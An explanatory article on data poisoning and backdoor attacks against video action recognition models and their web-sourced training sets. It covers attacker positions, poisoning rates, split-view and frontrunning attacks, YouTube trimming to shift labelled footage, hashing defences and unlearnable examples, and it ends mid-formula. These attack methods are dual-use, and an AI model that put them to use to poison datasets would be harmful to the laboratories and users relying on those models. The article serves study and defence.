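# Why video action recognition models and their datasets are vulnerable to data poisoning

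## How video classifiers are trained and how poisoning works

Video action recognition is the task of assigning a video clip to one of a fixed list of human actions, such as brushing teeth or playing the violin. *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists surveillance, self-driving cars and reading sign language among its uses. The neural networks that do this task learn from thousands or hundreds of thousands of labelled clips, many of which strangers filmed and put on YouTube.

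Data poisoning means altering some of the training examples so that the resulting model misbehaves. Most research on it concerns still images. A video gives a poisoner more places to make changes, because it has many frames and usually a soundtrack. But the software that feeds videos to a model discards most of the frames and part of each one it keeps, so much of what a poisoner adds may never reach the model. Which effect is larger depends on the stage of training, so it helps to follow one video through every stage.

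Here, "clip" means the short run of frames that a model receives as one input, which is how model builders use the word. Dataset makers also use it for the trimmed recordings, usually a few seconds long, that they label and count. Those recordings are called "labelled clips" below.

### From upload to prediction

A video of a friend climbing a tree, uploaded to YouTube, could end up in Kinetics, the large dataset that DeepMind built from the site. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) describes the process. The researchers started with a list of actions and searched for videos with matching titles. They then ran an image classifier for "climbing tree" over the frames and marked the two moments with the strongest response. The classifier had been trained on pictures that Google Image Search users had favoured for that query. Each ten-second excerpt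 included the five seconds before and after a marked moment.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, then watched each excerpt without sound and answered whether they could see a human performing the action. An excerpt needed three yes votes from at most five workers. Each batch of twenty included two excerpts with known answers, and workers who got fewer than half of these right saw a warning. Kay and colleagues then kept one excerpt per YouTube link, which removed about 20% of the approved material. To catch re-uploads, they compared averaged image features from 25 frames of each video, which removed a further 15%. Their last manual check concentrated on the examples that a trained classifier had scored lowest.

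These checks test whether the excerpt shows the named action or repeats another excerpt. A video that shows tree climbing and also carries a faint added pattern could pass them all.

DeepMind distributes Kinetics as a list of web addresses and time intervals, so each laboratory downloads the videos itself. Uploaders delete videos or make them private, so later downloads contain fewer clips. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020) reports that 220,033 of the 246,245 original training clips in the 400-action edition, or 89%, were still available in October 2020.

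After the download, software decodes the compressed file into frames. Kinetics videos keep the resolution and frame rate they came with. *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) describes UCF-101, an older and smaller YouTube collection whose videos were all converted to 25 frames per second and 320×240 pixels, then compressed again. Any fine pixel pattern in an upload would have had to survive this conversion and recompression.

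The next step is frame sampling, which selects the frames of a video that the model receives. A labelled clip in UCF-101 lasts 7.21 seconds on average, about 180 frames, and few models take that many at once. In *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, Carreira and Zisserman (2017) trained their main model on 64 consecutive frames, or 2.56 seconds of video, starting from a random frame. They also scaled the video so that its shorter side was 256 pixels, cropped a random 224×224 square and sometimes mirrored it. For a 320×240 video, the square covers a little over half of the picture. The training program repeats these random choices each time it returns to a video, so the model rarely receives exactly the same input twice.

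The clip then enters the backbone, a pretrained part of the model that developers reuse for new tasks. The backbone turns the clip into features, a long list of numbers. A classifier, often a single layer, turns the features into one score per action. Developers seldom train a backbone from scratch on a small dataset. In *TSM*, Lin, Gan and Han (2018) judged UCF-101 and the similar-sized HMDB-51 too small for this, so they started from a network already trained on Kinetics.

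At test time a model usually gets several looks at the same video. Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition*, took ten clips spaced evenly along each video and three crops of each, which makes thirty views. If p₁(c), …, p_K(c) are the scores between 0 and 1 that K views give to class c, the video's score for that class is the mean,

(p₁(c) + … + p_K(c)) / K,

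and the class with the highest mean becomes the prediction. An added pattern that appears in only three of thirty views can therefore move the mean for any class by at most 0.1. The number of views varies a good deal: Smaira and colleagues tested on eight clips, and Lin and colleagues used ten for Kinetics and two for smaller datasets. When Lin and colleagues wanted speed they used a single clip with a single central crop, and then averaging offers no such protection.

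### How the models handle time

A network that classifies each frame separately and averages the results cannot distinguish opening a door from closing it. The main model families overcome this limitation in different ways.

In the CNN+LSTM design, a convolutional neural network (CNN) processes each video frame separately by sliding small learned filters across it. A recurrent layer called a long short-term memory (LSTM) then processes the resulting features in order, updating an internal state at each step. Carreira and Zisserman's version took one frame in five, for 25 frames over five seconds, and at test time used only the output at the last frame. Because the LSTM receives only high-level summaries of frames, small movements may be lost before they reach it.

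The filters in a 3D convolutional network extend over neighbouring frames as well as neighbouring pixels, so the first layer can already respond to motion. Carreira and Zisserman's I3D ("inflated 3D") builds these filters from an image network by copying each 2D filter N times along the time axis and dividing the weights by N. A still picture repeated as a video then produces the same response as the picture did in the original network, so I3D begins its training as an image classifier extended over time.

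In *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition*, Tran, Wang and colleagues (2017) replaced each 3D filter of t frames by d×d pixels with a d×d filter within each frame, followed by a filter of length t across frames. Their R(2+1)D network has about as many parameters as the full 3D version and reached lower training and test error. S3D separates space and time similarly.

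SlowFast runs two 3D networks side by side. In one configuration, the slow pathway receives 4 frames from a 64-frame stretch of video, and the fast pathway receives 32 from the same stretch. The fast pathway has an eighth as many channels (parallel feature maps) as the slow one and does about a fifth of the total computation. Connections carry its features to the slow pathway.

The temporal shift module (TSM) adapts an ordinary image network to video by moving one eighth of the feature channels forward one frame and another eighth back one frame before certain layers. This mixes each frame's features with those of its neighbours, and each additional shift extends the range by two frames. The shift only moves data in memory and requires no arithmetic.

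**Video transformers** cut a clip into small patches, or into blocks that span a few frames, and turn each into a vector called a token. Self-attention then updates every token with a weighted mixture of the others, however far apart they are in the picture or in time. Because it compares every pair of tokens, the computation grows with the square of their number. *A Heterogeneous Two-Stream Framework for Video Action Recognition with Comparative Fusion Analysis* (2026) summarises the usual ways to reduce this: TimeSformer applies attention over space and time separately, ViViT has several variants of this separation, MViT pools tokens as the network gets deeper, and Video Swin restricts attention to windows that shift from layer to layer.

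How much a trained model relies on temporal information depends on the dataset as well as the model's design. Lin and colleagues compared TSM with a network of the same size that averages over frames. TSM raised accuracy from 70.6% to 74.1% on Kinetics and from 91.7% to 95.9% on UCF-101. On Something-Something V2, where the order of events matters much more, it raised accuracy from 30.4% to 61.7%. These results suggest that most clips in Kinetics and UCF-101 can be recognised from individual frames, so a planted pattern could work on these datasets without containing any motion.

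Those comparisons date from 2018, and transformers have since overtaken convolutional networks. *Two-Stream temporal transformer for video action classification* (2026) reports that transformers perform better on all the datasets just named and on HMDB-51. Fadaei, Maleki and Dehaqani (2026) report in *Brain-Aligned Multi-Stream Video Transformers with Sparse Self-Selection* that the best results on Kinetics-400 and Something-Something V2 come from transformers pretrained on web collections of more than 36 million videos or a million hours.

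Developers then reuse such a backbone. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, tests its backbone by leaving it unchanged and training only a four-layer classifier on top. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) continue the series in *V-JEPA 2.1*. *CAS-FD* (2026), which covers telling fouls from dives, has only 400 training clips, so it starts from VideoMAE, a transformer that learned by filling in hidden parts of videos. State-space models such as VideoMamba are newer and process a long sequence without comparing every pair of tokens. *Multi-Scale Latent Temporal Compression Attention and Video-Text Cross Attention Fusion* (2026) lists them after transformers.

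Researchers still use convolutional models. *Appearance-free Action Recognition* (2026), for example, includes I3D and SlowFast among its comparison models, alongside MViTv2 and TimeSformer. Much of the evidence on poisoning also comes from experiments on convolutional models. In *Look, Listen, and Attack*, Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) attacked I3D, SlowFast and TSM. Li and colleagues ran their main experiments on SlowFast, R(2+1)D, S3D and I3D, and put TimeSformer in an appendix. Whether an attack on I3D also works on a large pretrained transformer has to be tested separately.

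### Backdoors, triggers and labels

Most poisoning research on video concerns backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor to make a model predict a chosen label, called the target class, when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs. A trigger can be a small patch in a corner, a faint texture over the whole picture or an ordinary-looking fault such as motion blur.

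Hammoud and colleagues state the attack formally. Let D be a training set of N pairs (x, y), where x is a video and y its label, and let f be the classifier. The attacker chooses a target label t and a function G that takes a video and returns it with the trigger added. Some of the pairs stay as they were and form the clean part D_c. The attacker replaces the rest with pairs (G(x), t), which form the poisoned part D_p. Training then proceeds on both parts together and looks for the parameters of f that minimise

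the average of L(f(x), y) over all pairs (x, y) in D_c ∪ D_p,

where L is the usual loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the listed label. The attacker hopes for two outcomes:

- f(G(x)) = t for a video x of any class;
- f(x) = y on videos without the trigger, as often as for a model trained on clean data.

The attacker does not need to change the training procedure. The network learns the actions from the clean pairs. The poisoned pairs show many different actions under the target label t, and the trigger is the only thing those videos have in common, so the network can fit them most easily by associating the trigger with t.

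This describes a poisoned-label attack, in which the altered examples also carry a wrong label. Anyone who watches one can spot the mismatch, such as a video of tree climbing labelled "archery". A clean-label attack avoids that by leaving the correct label in place. To connect the trigger with t, the attacker alters videos that already belong to the target class, so the poisoned pairs are (G(x), y) with y = t. The network learns this connection less strongly, because a real archery video contains plenty of ordinary evidence for "archery" and the network can fit the label without using the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes image attacks from 2019 that kept the correct labels and also perturbed or synthesised the picture itself.

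Researchers describe a backdoor experiment with three numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered, |D_p| / |D| in the notation above. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class when they contain the trigger.

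That last definition counts only videos from other classes, whereas Abbasi and colleagues' formula averages over the whole test set. If the test set includes archery videos, an unpoisoned model that recognises them will seem to respond to an "archery" trigger. This adds at most about one percentage point with 101 classes of equal size, but it could add fifty with two.

A backdoored model keeps high accuracy on clean videos, unlike a model poisoned to lower its accuracy in general. If an attacker scrambles training labels at random, accuracy drops on ordinary test videos, and a buyer can measure the drop. A backdoored model can pass the same test because the buyer's videos do not contain the trigger.

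Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples, which are test inputs with small changes that make a model err. An attacker using adversarial examples does not change the training data or the model, but exploits weaknesses that ordinary training produced. A backdoor attacker plants the rule before or during training, then presents the trigger at test time. If the trigger occurs naturally, as blur does, it may appear at test time without the attacker's involvement.

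### Three attackers

How much an attacker can do depends on where that person stands in the pipeline.

An uploader controls a video's pixels, its sound and often its title, which is how candidate videos for Kinetics were found. Other people decide whether the video shows the action, so the uploader doesn't control the label and is mostly limited to clean-label attacks. The uploader also can't choose which ten seconds the collectors cut out, which frames the training program samples or where it crops them, and no dataset is guaranteed to include the video.

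A labeller or dataset maintainer can also change labels. The maintainer has more power because they edit the final list and can add, drop or relabel any video, whereas a single crowd worker on Kinetics had one vote among as many as five. Li and colleagues assume an attacker roughly like a maintainer, who knows the list of classes and can insert mislabelled videos into the training set but does not know which model the victim will train.

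An attacker who trains or supplies the model controls the whole training run. In Hammoud and colleagues' account, the victim hands over the data and network design, then accepts the trained model if it performs well on a private validation set. The attacker can choose which examples to poison, set the training schedule and place the trigger on the exact frames the model will receive. A supplier can also edit the model's parameters directly without changing the data, an attack that Abbasi and colleagues classify separately from data poisoning.

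Published experiments do not always match the attacker they describe. Li and colleagues reduced every video to 32 frames before adding the trigger to those frames. Someone who contributes full-length files cannot do this, because the victim's software picks the frames later. In most of their tests, Hammoud and colleagues likewise altered every frame of the sampled clips. This fits their assumption that the attacker trains the model, but it is weaker evidence of what an uploader could do.

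### How many videos an attack touches

Studies of video poisoning often use the same few benchmarks. One is UCF-101, which has 13,320 labelled clips in 101 classes, about 27 hours in all. Researchers at the University of Central Florida downloaded the videos from YouTube and removed irrelevant ones by hand. They kept the sound for only 51 of the classes.

HMDB-51's clips come mostly from films, with a small proportion from YouTube and other public sources (Garrote, Jhuang and colleagues, 2011, *A Large Video Database for Human Motion Recognition*). Kay and colleagues count 6,766 labelled clips, while Serre Lab's official page, *HMDB51*, lists 6,849.

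Kinetics began in 2017 with 306,245 labelled clips of 400 actions. Its largest edition, Kinetics-700-2020, has about 648,000 clips of 700 actions.

The following table uses Kay and colleagues' counts. Its last two columns show what altering 30% of one average-sized class would involve.

| Dataset | Classes | Labelled clips | Source videos | 30% of one class | Share of whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
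| HMDB-51 | 51 | 6,766 | 3,312 | about 40 clips | 0.59% |
| UCF-101 | 101 | 13,320 | 2,500 | about 40 clips | 0.30% |
| Kinetics-400 | 400 | 306,245 | 306,245 | about 230 clips | 0.075% |

UCF-101 has 13,320 labelled clips in 101 classes, or about 132 clips per class. An attack that poisons 30% of the target class therefore poisons about 40 clips, which is 0.3% of the whole dataset. Either figure could be reported as the poisoning rate, so a percentage is ambiguous unless it is clear whether it refers to the target class or the whole dataset.

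A clean-label attacker who alters only the target class can poison at most about 1% of UCF-101, even by altering every video in that class. Hammoud and colleagues poisoned 10% of the whole training set, and Li and colleagues selected 20% of the training examples in every class. Applied to all of UCF-101, those rates would mean about 1,300 and 2,700 labelled clips. An attacker could use that many poisoned clips for a single target class only by also changing labels.

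The number of uploads can be much smaller than the number of labelled clips. UCF-101 divides each class into 25 groups of four to seven clips, and according to the Center for Research in Computer Vision's *UCF101* page, the clips in a group come from one long video. Forty clips of one action therefore correspond to about eight source videos. UCF-101 has been complete since 2012, so this figure applies only to a new dataset built in the same way. Kinetics takes one excerpt per video, so an uploader would need about 230 different videos of the same action, all of which would have to pass the voting and the duplicate search.

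## Collecting video from the web

A poisoner would struggle to get 230 videos of one action into Kinetics, mainly because people check every clip. Most larger collections have no such check. They hold tens of millions of clips or more, and their makers either take labels from text accompanying the videos or generate them with another model. Developers use these collections mainly to pretrain backbones. A poisoner's chances depend on who supplies the label and whether the footage a laboratory downloads is still what the collectors saw.

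### Who supplies the label

Even in Kinetics, it was easier to get a clip into some classes than others. In 2020 Smaira and colleagues added clips to the 123 classes that had fewer than 700 labelled clips. They searched YouTube in four languages, with synonyms and different verb forms, and still rejected most of what they found. They accepted about 38% of the candidates for "stacking dice", but only 2% of those for "twiddling fingers", mostly because the workers did not see the action in the rest. A video made to show finger twiddling would have had a far better chance than the average candidate, and little competition. An accepted clip can also stay in the dataset through several editions. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset* (2019) describes Kinetics-700 as almost a superset of the previous edition.

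Ghadiyaram, Feiszli and colleagues at Facebook (2019) labeled videos without voting. In *Large-scale weakly-supervised pre-training for video action recognition*, they used 65 million public videos from a social media site, with the uploaders' hashtags as labels. For "catching a fish", they downloaded videos with tags such as #catchfish and #fishcatching. If a video matched several labels, they picked one at random. Nobody checked whether a fish appeared. Pretraining on these videos still raised one model's accuracy on Kinetics from 67.0% to 74.8%, which suggests that a large model can tolerate many careless labels, though it may not tolerate labels chosen to mislead it.

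Meta has since applied the method at a much larger scale. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 10 billion pairs of videos and hashtags from Instagram. Meta merged hashtags with similar meanings, kept the posts that matched its list, and sampled common hashtags less often and rare ones more often. This resampling gives the model a wider vocabulary, but it also gives a mislabelled video more weight in training if its hashtag is rare. Uploaders write the hashtags, so they can carry out a poisoned-label attack, which they could not do on Kinetics.

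*Learning Video Representations from Textual Web Supervision* (2020) pretrained an S3D network on 70 million video clips, using their titles and other attached text as supervision. The network reached 67.4% accuracy on HMDB-51, or 75.9% with further training on Kinetics-700.

The captions in *HowTo100M* are what the person in the video is saying. Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019) built the dataset by taking 23,611 practical tasks from the instruction site WikiHow and searching YouTube for "how to" followed by each one. From the top 200 results they kept videos with English subtitles, at least 100 views, at least 100 words and a length of at most 2,000 seconds. Each line of subtitles became the caption for the few seconds of footage it accompanied, so an average video produced 110 captioned clips. The subtitles came either from the uploader or from YouTube's speech recognition and translation,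 and in both cases the uploader controls the text, by typing or speaking it.

A false caption would not stand out in this collection. Miech and colleagues inspected 400 random pairs and found that only 51% of the captions mentioned at least one object or action visible in the footage. Speakers ask viewers to subscribe, for example, or describe a step before they do it. A filter strict enough to remove deliberate mismatches would therefore also remove close to half of the legitimate pairs. Miech and colleagues also kept re-uploaded copies, judging that duplicates did not matter at that scale, whereas the Kinetics team searched for them.

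Later collections rely more on captions written by models. *InternVid* (Wang, He et al., 2023) gathered 2 million videos from popular YouTube channels and 5.1 million more by searching for 6,104 action phrases. It saved the titles, descriptions and tags but did not use them as captions. Software cut the videos into clips at scene changes. One image model described the middle frame of each clip, another described a series of frames, and a language model merged the descriptions of the series into a sentence.

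Someone whose video is collected for InternVid can't write its caption, but does supply the pixels that the captioning models describe. These models, like other neural networks, are vulnerable to adversarial examples, so a small change to a picture could in principle produce a false description. The caption of the middle frame is more exposed than the caption built from many frames, because it depends on a single picture.

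*Panda-70M* (Chen, Chao and colleagues, 2024) still uses some of the uploader's text to caption videos. It ran eight captioning models on every clip, and some of them also used the video's description and subtitles. Another model, trained on 100,000 videos for which people had picked the best of the eight captions, then chose the one that best matched the footage. A misleading description can therefore affect some of the candidate captions, but a false caption enters the dataset only if this model chooses it over the others.

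It is hard to judge how much protection the selection step gives. The model picked the same caption as the annotator 35.9% of the time, compared with 44.9% for other people. Often several captions were equally good, so disagreement did not always mean a bad choice. Chen and colleagues tested only honest captions, and the results could be quite different with deliberately false ones.

The table compares the main collections. The hours for Kinetics are an estimate from its ten-second clips.

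| Collection | Videos | Clips | Hours | Source of the label or caption | What an uploader can influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-700-2020 | 648,000 | 648,000 | 1,800 | Action name, confirmed by at least three workers | Footage |
| HowTo100M | 1.22 million | 136 million | 134,000 | Subtitles | Footage and caption |
| WTS-70M (titles) | 70 million | 70 million | 194,000 | Title and other metadata | Footage and label |
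| InternVid | 7.1 million | 234 million | 760,000 | Models that look at frames | Footage, and the caption only through it |
| Panda-70M | 3.8 million | 70.8 million | 167,000 | Models that look at footage, some of which also read the uploader's text | Footage, and the caption in part |
| Meta's Instagram collection | 10 billion pairs | not applicable | about 10 million | Hashtags | Footage and label |

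YouTube remains the usual source. *CI-VID* (2025), a dataset for training video generators, also began with YouTube videos. Annotators screened channels for resolution, colour, motion and watermarks but did not restrict content, and later filters removed more than 80% of the clips. Both steps check quality, so a well-filmed poisoned video could pass them. Collections also stay in use for years. *Advancing Video-Text Pretraining with Multi-View Captions* (2026) pretrains on a 10-million-clip subset of InternVid, so a false caption from 2023 could still affect a model today.

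### What happened when researchers bought expired domains

The attacks described so far require the poisoner to act before the data is collected, but image datasets can also be poisoned afterwards. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive or raise privacy and copyright problems. The maintainer sees each image once, when compiling the list. Each laboratory downloads the image later, and by then whoever controls the address may have replaced it.

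Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues call this split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). The 2024 revision covers the attack and the response to it. The paper assumes a poisoner who has little money and no inside knowledge, and who cannot change the captions or add anything to the list.

Owners often let domain names lapse, and an attacker can then buy them instead of breaking into the website. The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets from each of two data centres, once in May 2022 and once in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They ranked the buyable domains by the number of pictures per dollar.

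For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the pictures, depending on the dataset. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections with hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, would have cost $60. That is roughly 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. New datasets are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting it.

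The attack only reaches people who download the list after the purchase. To count them, the researchers bought six domains for each dataset, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also tested whether so few pictures would matter, using their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten objects, they found 1,000 pictures on buyable domains whose captions mentioned the object. They replaced all 1,000 with one unrelated picture, which altered 0.00025% of the dataset per object. They then trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. It mislabeled the planted picture in 60% of cases. In a similar test, they got a safety filter to flag harmless pictures as unsafe about 90% of the time.

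Each of these attacks affected one fixed picture, and no trigger caused the same error in other pictures, so they were not backdoors. A backdoor has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen, which may take more poisoned examples. Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already used the method, and found none.

The ten datasets all contain still images rather than video. Three pair photographs of faces with names, and seven pair pictures with captions. The revised version adds three more collections of web text and images from 2023, none of which came with hashes that would reveal a changed file.

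### Why YouTube addresses are harder to take over

The large video-text datasets are mostly based on YouTube (*Vision-Language Pre-training*, 2022), and Google is unlikely to let youtube.com expire. According to YouTube's help page *Replace or delete your video*, an uploader can't replace a video, because every new upload gets a new URL. If someone deletes a video, the dataset keeps a dead link that a stranger can't take over.

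Dead links are common, however. In October 2020, Smaira and colleagues found that Kinetics-400 had lost 11% of its clips, Kinetics-600 had lost 5% of its training clips, and Kinetics-700, then about fifteen months old, had lost 2%. The datasets were shrinking by roughly 2% to 3% a year. If Kinetics-400 kept shrinking at its early pace, about a quarter of it would be gone by the end of 2026.

Deletions slightly help a poisoner, because honest uploaders take down some of their videos and a poisoner would leave theirs up. Suppose 30% of the videos in one Kinetics-400 class were poisoned in 2017. If 11% of the other videos then disappeared and all the poisoned ones stayed up, the poisoned share would have grown to about 32%. It would still be 30% for a laboratory that kept its original download.

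The original uploader can still edit a video after publishing it. YouTube's *Trim your videos* explains that they can cut out the beginning, middle or end without changing the URL, view count or comments. Such a cut can change which footage a dataset's time stamps point to. Suppose a Kinetics entry points to the stretch from 60 to 70 seconds. If the uploader later removes the first 30 seconds, the entry will point to what was originally at 90 to 100 seconds, but its label will stay the same.

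A trim can therefore turn a correctly labelled example into a mislabelled one long after the workers have voted. This would give an uploader some of the power of a dataset maintainer. However, trimming can only bring in footage from the original upload, and only laboratories that download the video afterwards would receive the altered clip. Most such shifts are probably innocent edits. YouTube also does not offer editing for videos of six hours or more, and uploaders outside its partner programme may be unable to save changes other than face blurring to a video with over 100,000 views.

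YouTube's rules on editing uploaded videos have changed before. In September 2011, YouTube (2011) announced that uploaders could rotate and stabilise their videos and boost contrast and colour while keeping the same video ID. These edits alter every frame. YouTube's current page on replacing videos mentions only trimming, information cards and changes to titles and descriptions.

Advertising may soon make the footage at a video's address more likely to change. YouTube's *New ways for creators to earn more with brand partnerships* (2025) announced slots in long videos where creators can insert a sponsor's segment and later remove or swap it. Tubefilter's *Let's make a deal* (2025) reported that testing would begin with a small group of creators. If downloaded copies include these segments, two laboratories could get different footage from the same address, and a new segment of a different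 length would shift the timing of everything after it.

Unlike YouTube, Vimeo lets uploaders replace a video while keeping its URL, according to its page *Replace video files without breaking existing URLs or embeds*. Vimeo's *Replace a video* explains that the site records each replacement as a new version. If a dataset were built from Vimeo links, the owner of any video in it could carry out split-view poisoning without buying a domain.

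On YouTube, a poisoner generally has to be the original uploader. For HowTo100M, 0.01% of the dataset is about 13,600 captioned clips, or about 124 videos of average length. Each of those videos would have had to rank among the top 200 results for its task and attract 100 views before the collectors searched. This takes much more work than buying lapsed domains for $60, though a determined person could do it. Carlini and colleagues' results don't show that 0.01% would be enough to poison a video model.

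### Edits timed before a snapshot

Carlini and colleagues' other attack, frontrunning, targets collections that copy a changing website at known times. Their example is Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but people who train language models mostly use official copies of the site, and a bad edit that is live when the copying program reaches the article stays in that copy permanently.

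English Wikipedia copies its articles on the 1st and 20th of each month, using several programs that work through them in order of ID number at a similar speed each time. The researchers used the record of which edits appeared in earlier copies to predict when a program would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. Around 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. By combining the prediction errors with the reversion times, they estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into the copies of 6.5% of articles. They made no edits themselves, and their estimate doesn't account for bans and limits on editing speed, which would lower the figure.

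They proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a day, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of them from a badly timed edit. Alternatively, it could hold each copy back and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

Little of this applies to video. Strangers can't edit someone else's YouTube video, so a poisoner doesn't have to time a change to be collected before an editor reverts it. The collectors of HowTo100M and InternVid also ran their own searches and didn't announce the dates in advance. Uploaders can change a title or description at any time, so one who knew when a search was coming could adjust the text to match it. Without knowing the date, they would do better to leave a suitable title in place.

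Holding data back could still help with video for a different reason. YouTube and its users remove some videos after publication, and a collector who rechecked every address before releasing the dataset would drop those. A poisoned video that looks ordinary would stay in the dataset, because nobody would have a reason to report it.

### Checking that a download is unchanged

Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash for each file to defend against split-view poisoning. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single bit gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. The maintainer computes the code when compiling the list. The laboratory computes it again after downloading and discards any file whose code does not match.

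Six image datasets, including LAION-400M, now publish SHA-256 hashes, and the most popular download program has an option to check them. Publishing hashes is not enough on its own, because two of the face datasets had included them for years and most of the download scripts people used ignored them.

Hash checks also reject files that have changed for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded the other 1.8 million. Requiring exact matches would have meant discarding these pictures, almost all of them presumably harmless. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional for this reason.

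Exact hashes would probably work less well for video. YouTube compresses each upload into several versions with different resolutions and formats, so two laboratories that download the same video on the same day can receive files that look the same but have different hashes. Recompressing the video years later also changes the hash, as does extracting a ten-second clip with different software. Exact hashes would work well if the dataset's maintainer distributed the video files directly, but then the laboratories would no longer depend on the web addresses.

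A perceptual hash tolerates such changes because it computes the code from how the picture looks, such as the pattern of light and dark areas in a shrunken copy, so similar pictures get similar codes. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. Carlini and colleagues warn that these would not stop a deliberate attack, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its code matches the original's. A picture with a faint trigger may not need adjusting, since perceptual hashes are designed to ignore small differences.

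The duplicate search for Kinetics worked in a similar way. Kay and colleagues averaged each video's features over 25 frames and treated two videos as copies if the cosine similarity of their averages exceeded 0.97, where 1 means that the features point in the same direction. They had to adjust this threshold for classes in which all the videos look alike, such as those filmed in snow or water. Averaging also hides anything that affects only a few frames.

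Still, perceptual hashes may be more useful for YouTube videos than for pictures on lapsed domains. Someone who buys a domain can serve any picture, including one made to fool the hash. A YouTube uploader can do little more than trim the video, and a trim that moves different footage into the labelled ten seconds usually changes what those seconds look like. Hashes taken at regular intervals along the excerpt would reveal this, unless the new footage closely resembled the old. They would not detect a trigger that was already in the video when the collectors first downloaded it, so collectors would also need methods that search a training set for poisoned clips.

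### Uploaders who don't want their videos used

Some people alter their own files so that nobody can train a good model on them. Researchers call these altered files unlearnable examples. This is a form of data poisoning, but it is meant to protect the owner's data, and it lowers the model's overall accuracy instead of planting a hidden rule.

The owner adds a faint pattern to each picture, chosen so that the pattern alone predicts the label. Neural networks tend to rely on easy clues, so during training the network learns the patterns and learns little about what the pictures show. It then does badly on ordinary test pictures because they lack the pattern, whereas a backdoored model fails when its pattern is present.

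Researchers have recently tried to make the patterns harder to remove. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines two patterns in a method called DUNE. One is a faint texture that makes the pictures of each class resemble a different class to a pretrained network. The other shifts the brightness of the red, green and blue channels by fixed amounts for each class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, models trained on DUNE's pictures had lower average test accuracy than models trained on the output of twelve earlier methods, even after the trainer applied one of seven defences.

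Compression is one of those defences, and YouTube applies it to every upload. It removes fine detail first, so a faint texture may not survive, while a shift in brightness over the whole picture is more likely to. Wang and colleagues designed the colour pattern partly for this reason, but they tested it against image compression, not video compression.

Their experiments used only still pictures. With video, the owner doesn't know which frames a training program will sample, so the pattern has to cover all of them. A few untouched frames could undo the protection, because a single frame is often enough to recognise an action in Kinetics or UCF-101. But the owner could also use a pattern that changes over time, which would give models that rely on motion an easy clue.

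Anyone acting alone faces a bigger obstacle, because in the standard formulation the owner alters every picture in the training set. An uploader with one video among several hundred in a Kinetics class can't do that, and the model will learn the action from the other videos. The altered video may contribute little to the model, which could be all the uploader wants, but the model's accuracy will hardly change. DUNE also chooses each picture's pattern by its class. A collection such as HowTo100M has millions of different captions instead of fixed classes, so its uploaders would need some other way to decide which videos share a pattern.

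## Pretraining on unlabelled video and reusing the result

HowTo100M and similar collections have no action labels, but developers can use them for self-supervised pretraining, which trains a backbone on a task made from the footage. Someone else can then add a small classifier and train it on a modest number of labelled clips. An attacker who poisons the unlabelled footage can't give it a wrong label, and may not know which actions later classifiers will have to recognise. But nobody checks the clips one by one, and everyone who uses the backbone also gets whatever it learned from them.

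### How a backbone learns without labels

VideoMAE learns by masked reconstruction. The training program cuts a clip into patches, hides most of them and trains the network to restore the missing pixels. To do this well, the network has to learn what usually appears together in a scene and how things move. Researchers still reuse its successor, VideoMAE V2. *The TIME Machine* (2026), for example, uses a released copy trained for 800 passes over UnlabeledHybrid-1M, a collection that includes 250,000 clips from Instagram.

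*V-JEPA 2* predicts features instead of pixels. The backbone E processes the visible patches x of a clip y, and a second network P, the predictor, estimates the features of the hidden patches. The correct answers come from Ē, a copy of the backbone that receives the whole clip. Training minimises

(1/|M|) Σ |P(E(x))ᵢ − Ē(y)ᵢ|, summed over the hidden patches i in M.

E could reduce this error to zero by giving every clip the same features, but those features would be useless. To prevent that, the training program sets Ē's weights to a moving average of E's instead of adjusting them to fit the predictions. Predicting features also lets the model ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

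In V-JEPA 2.1, Mur-Labadia and colleagues also counted the error on visible patches, because the older backbone kept little information about small parts of the picture. The score on a test of labelling each region of a photograph rose from 22.2 to 33.8, but accuracy on Something-Something V2 fell from 72.8% to 62.5%. Accuracy recovered to 72.1% when they applied the same training task at several depths of the network.

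Contrastive video-text training uses captions. One network turns clips into features and another does the same for captions, and training brings each clip close to its own caption and away from the others in the batch. If vᵢ and tᵢ are the features of clip i and its caption, the loss for that clip is

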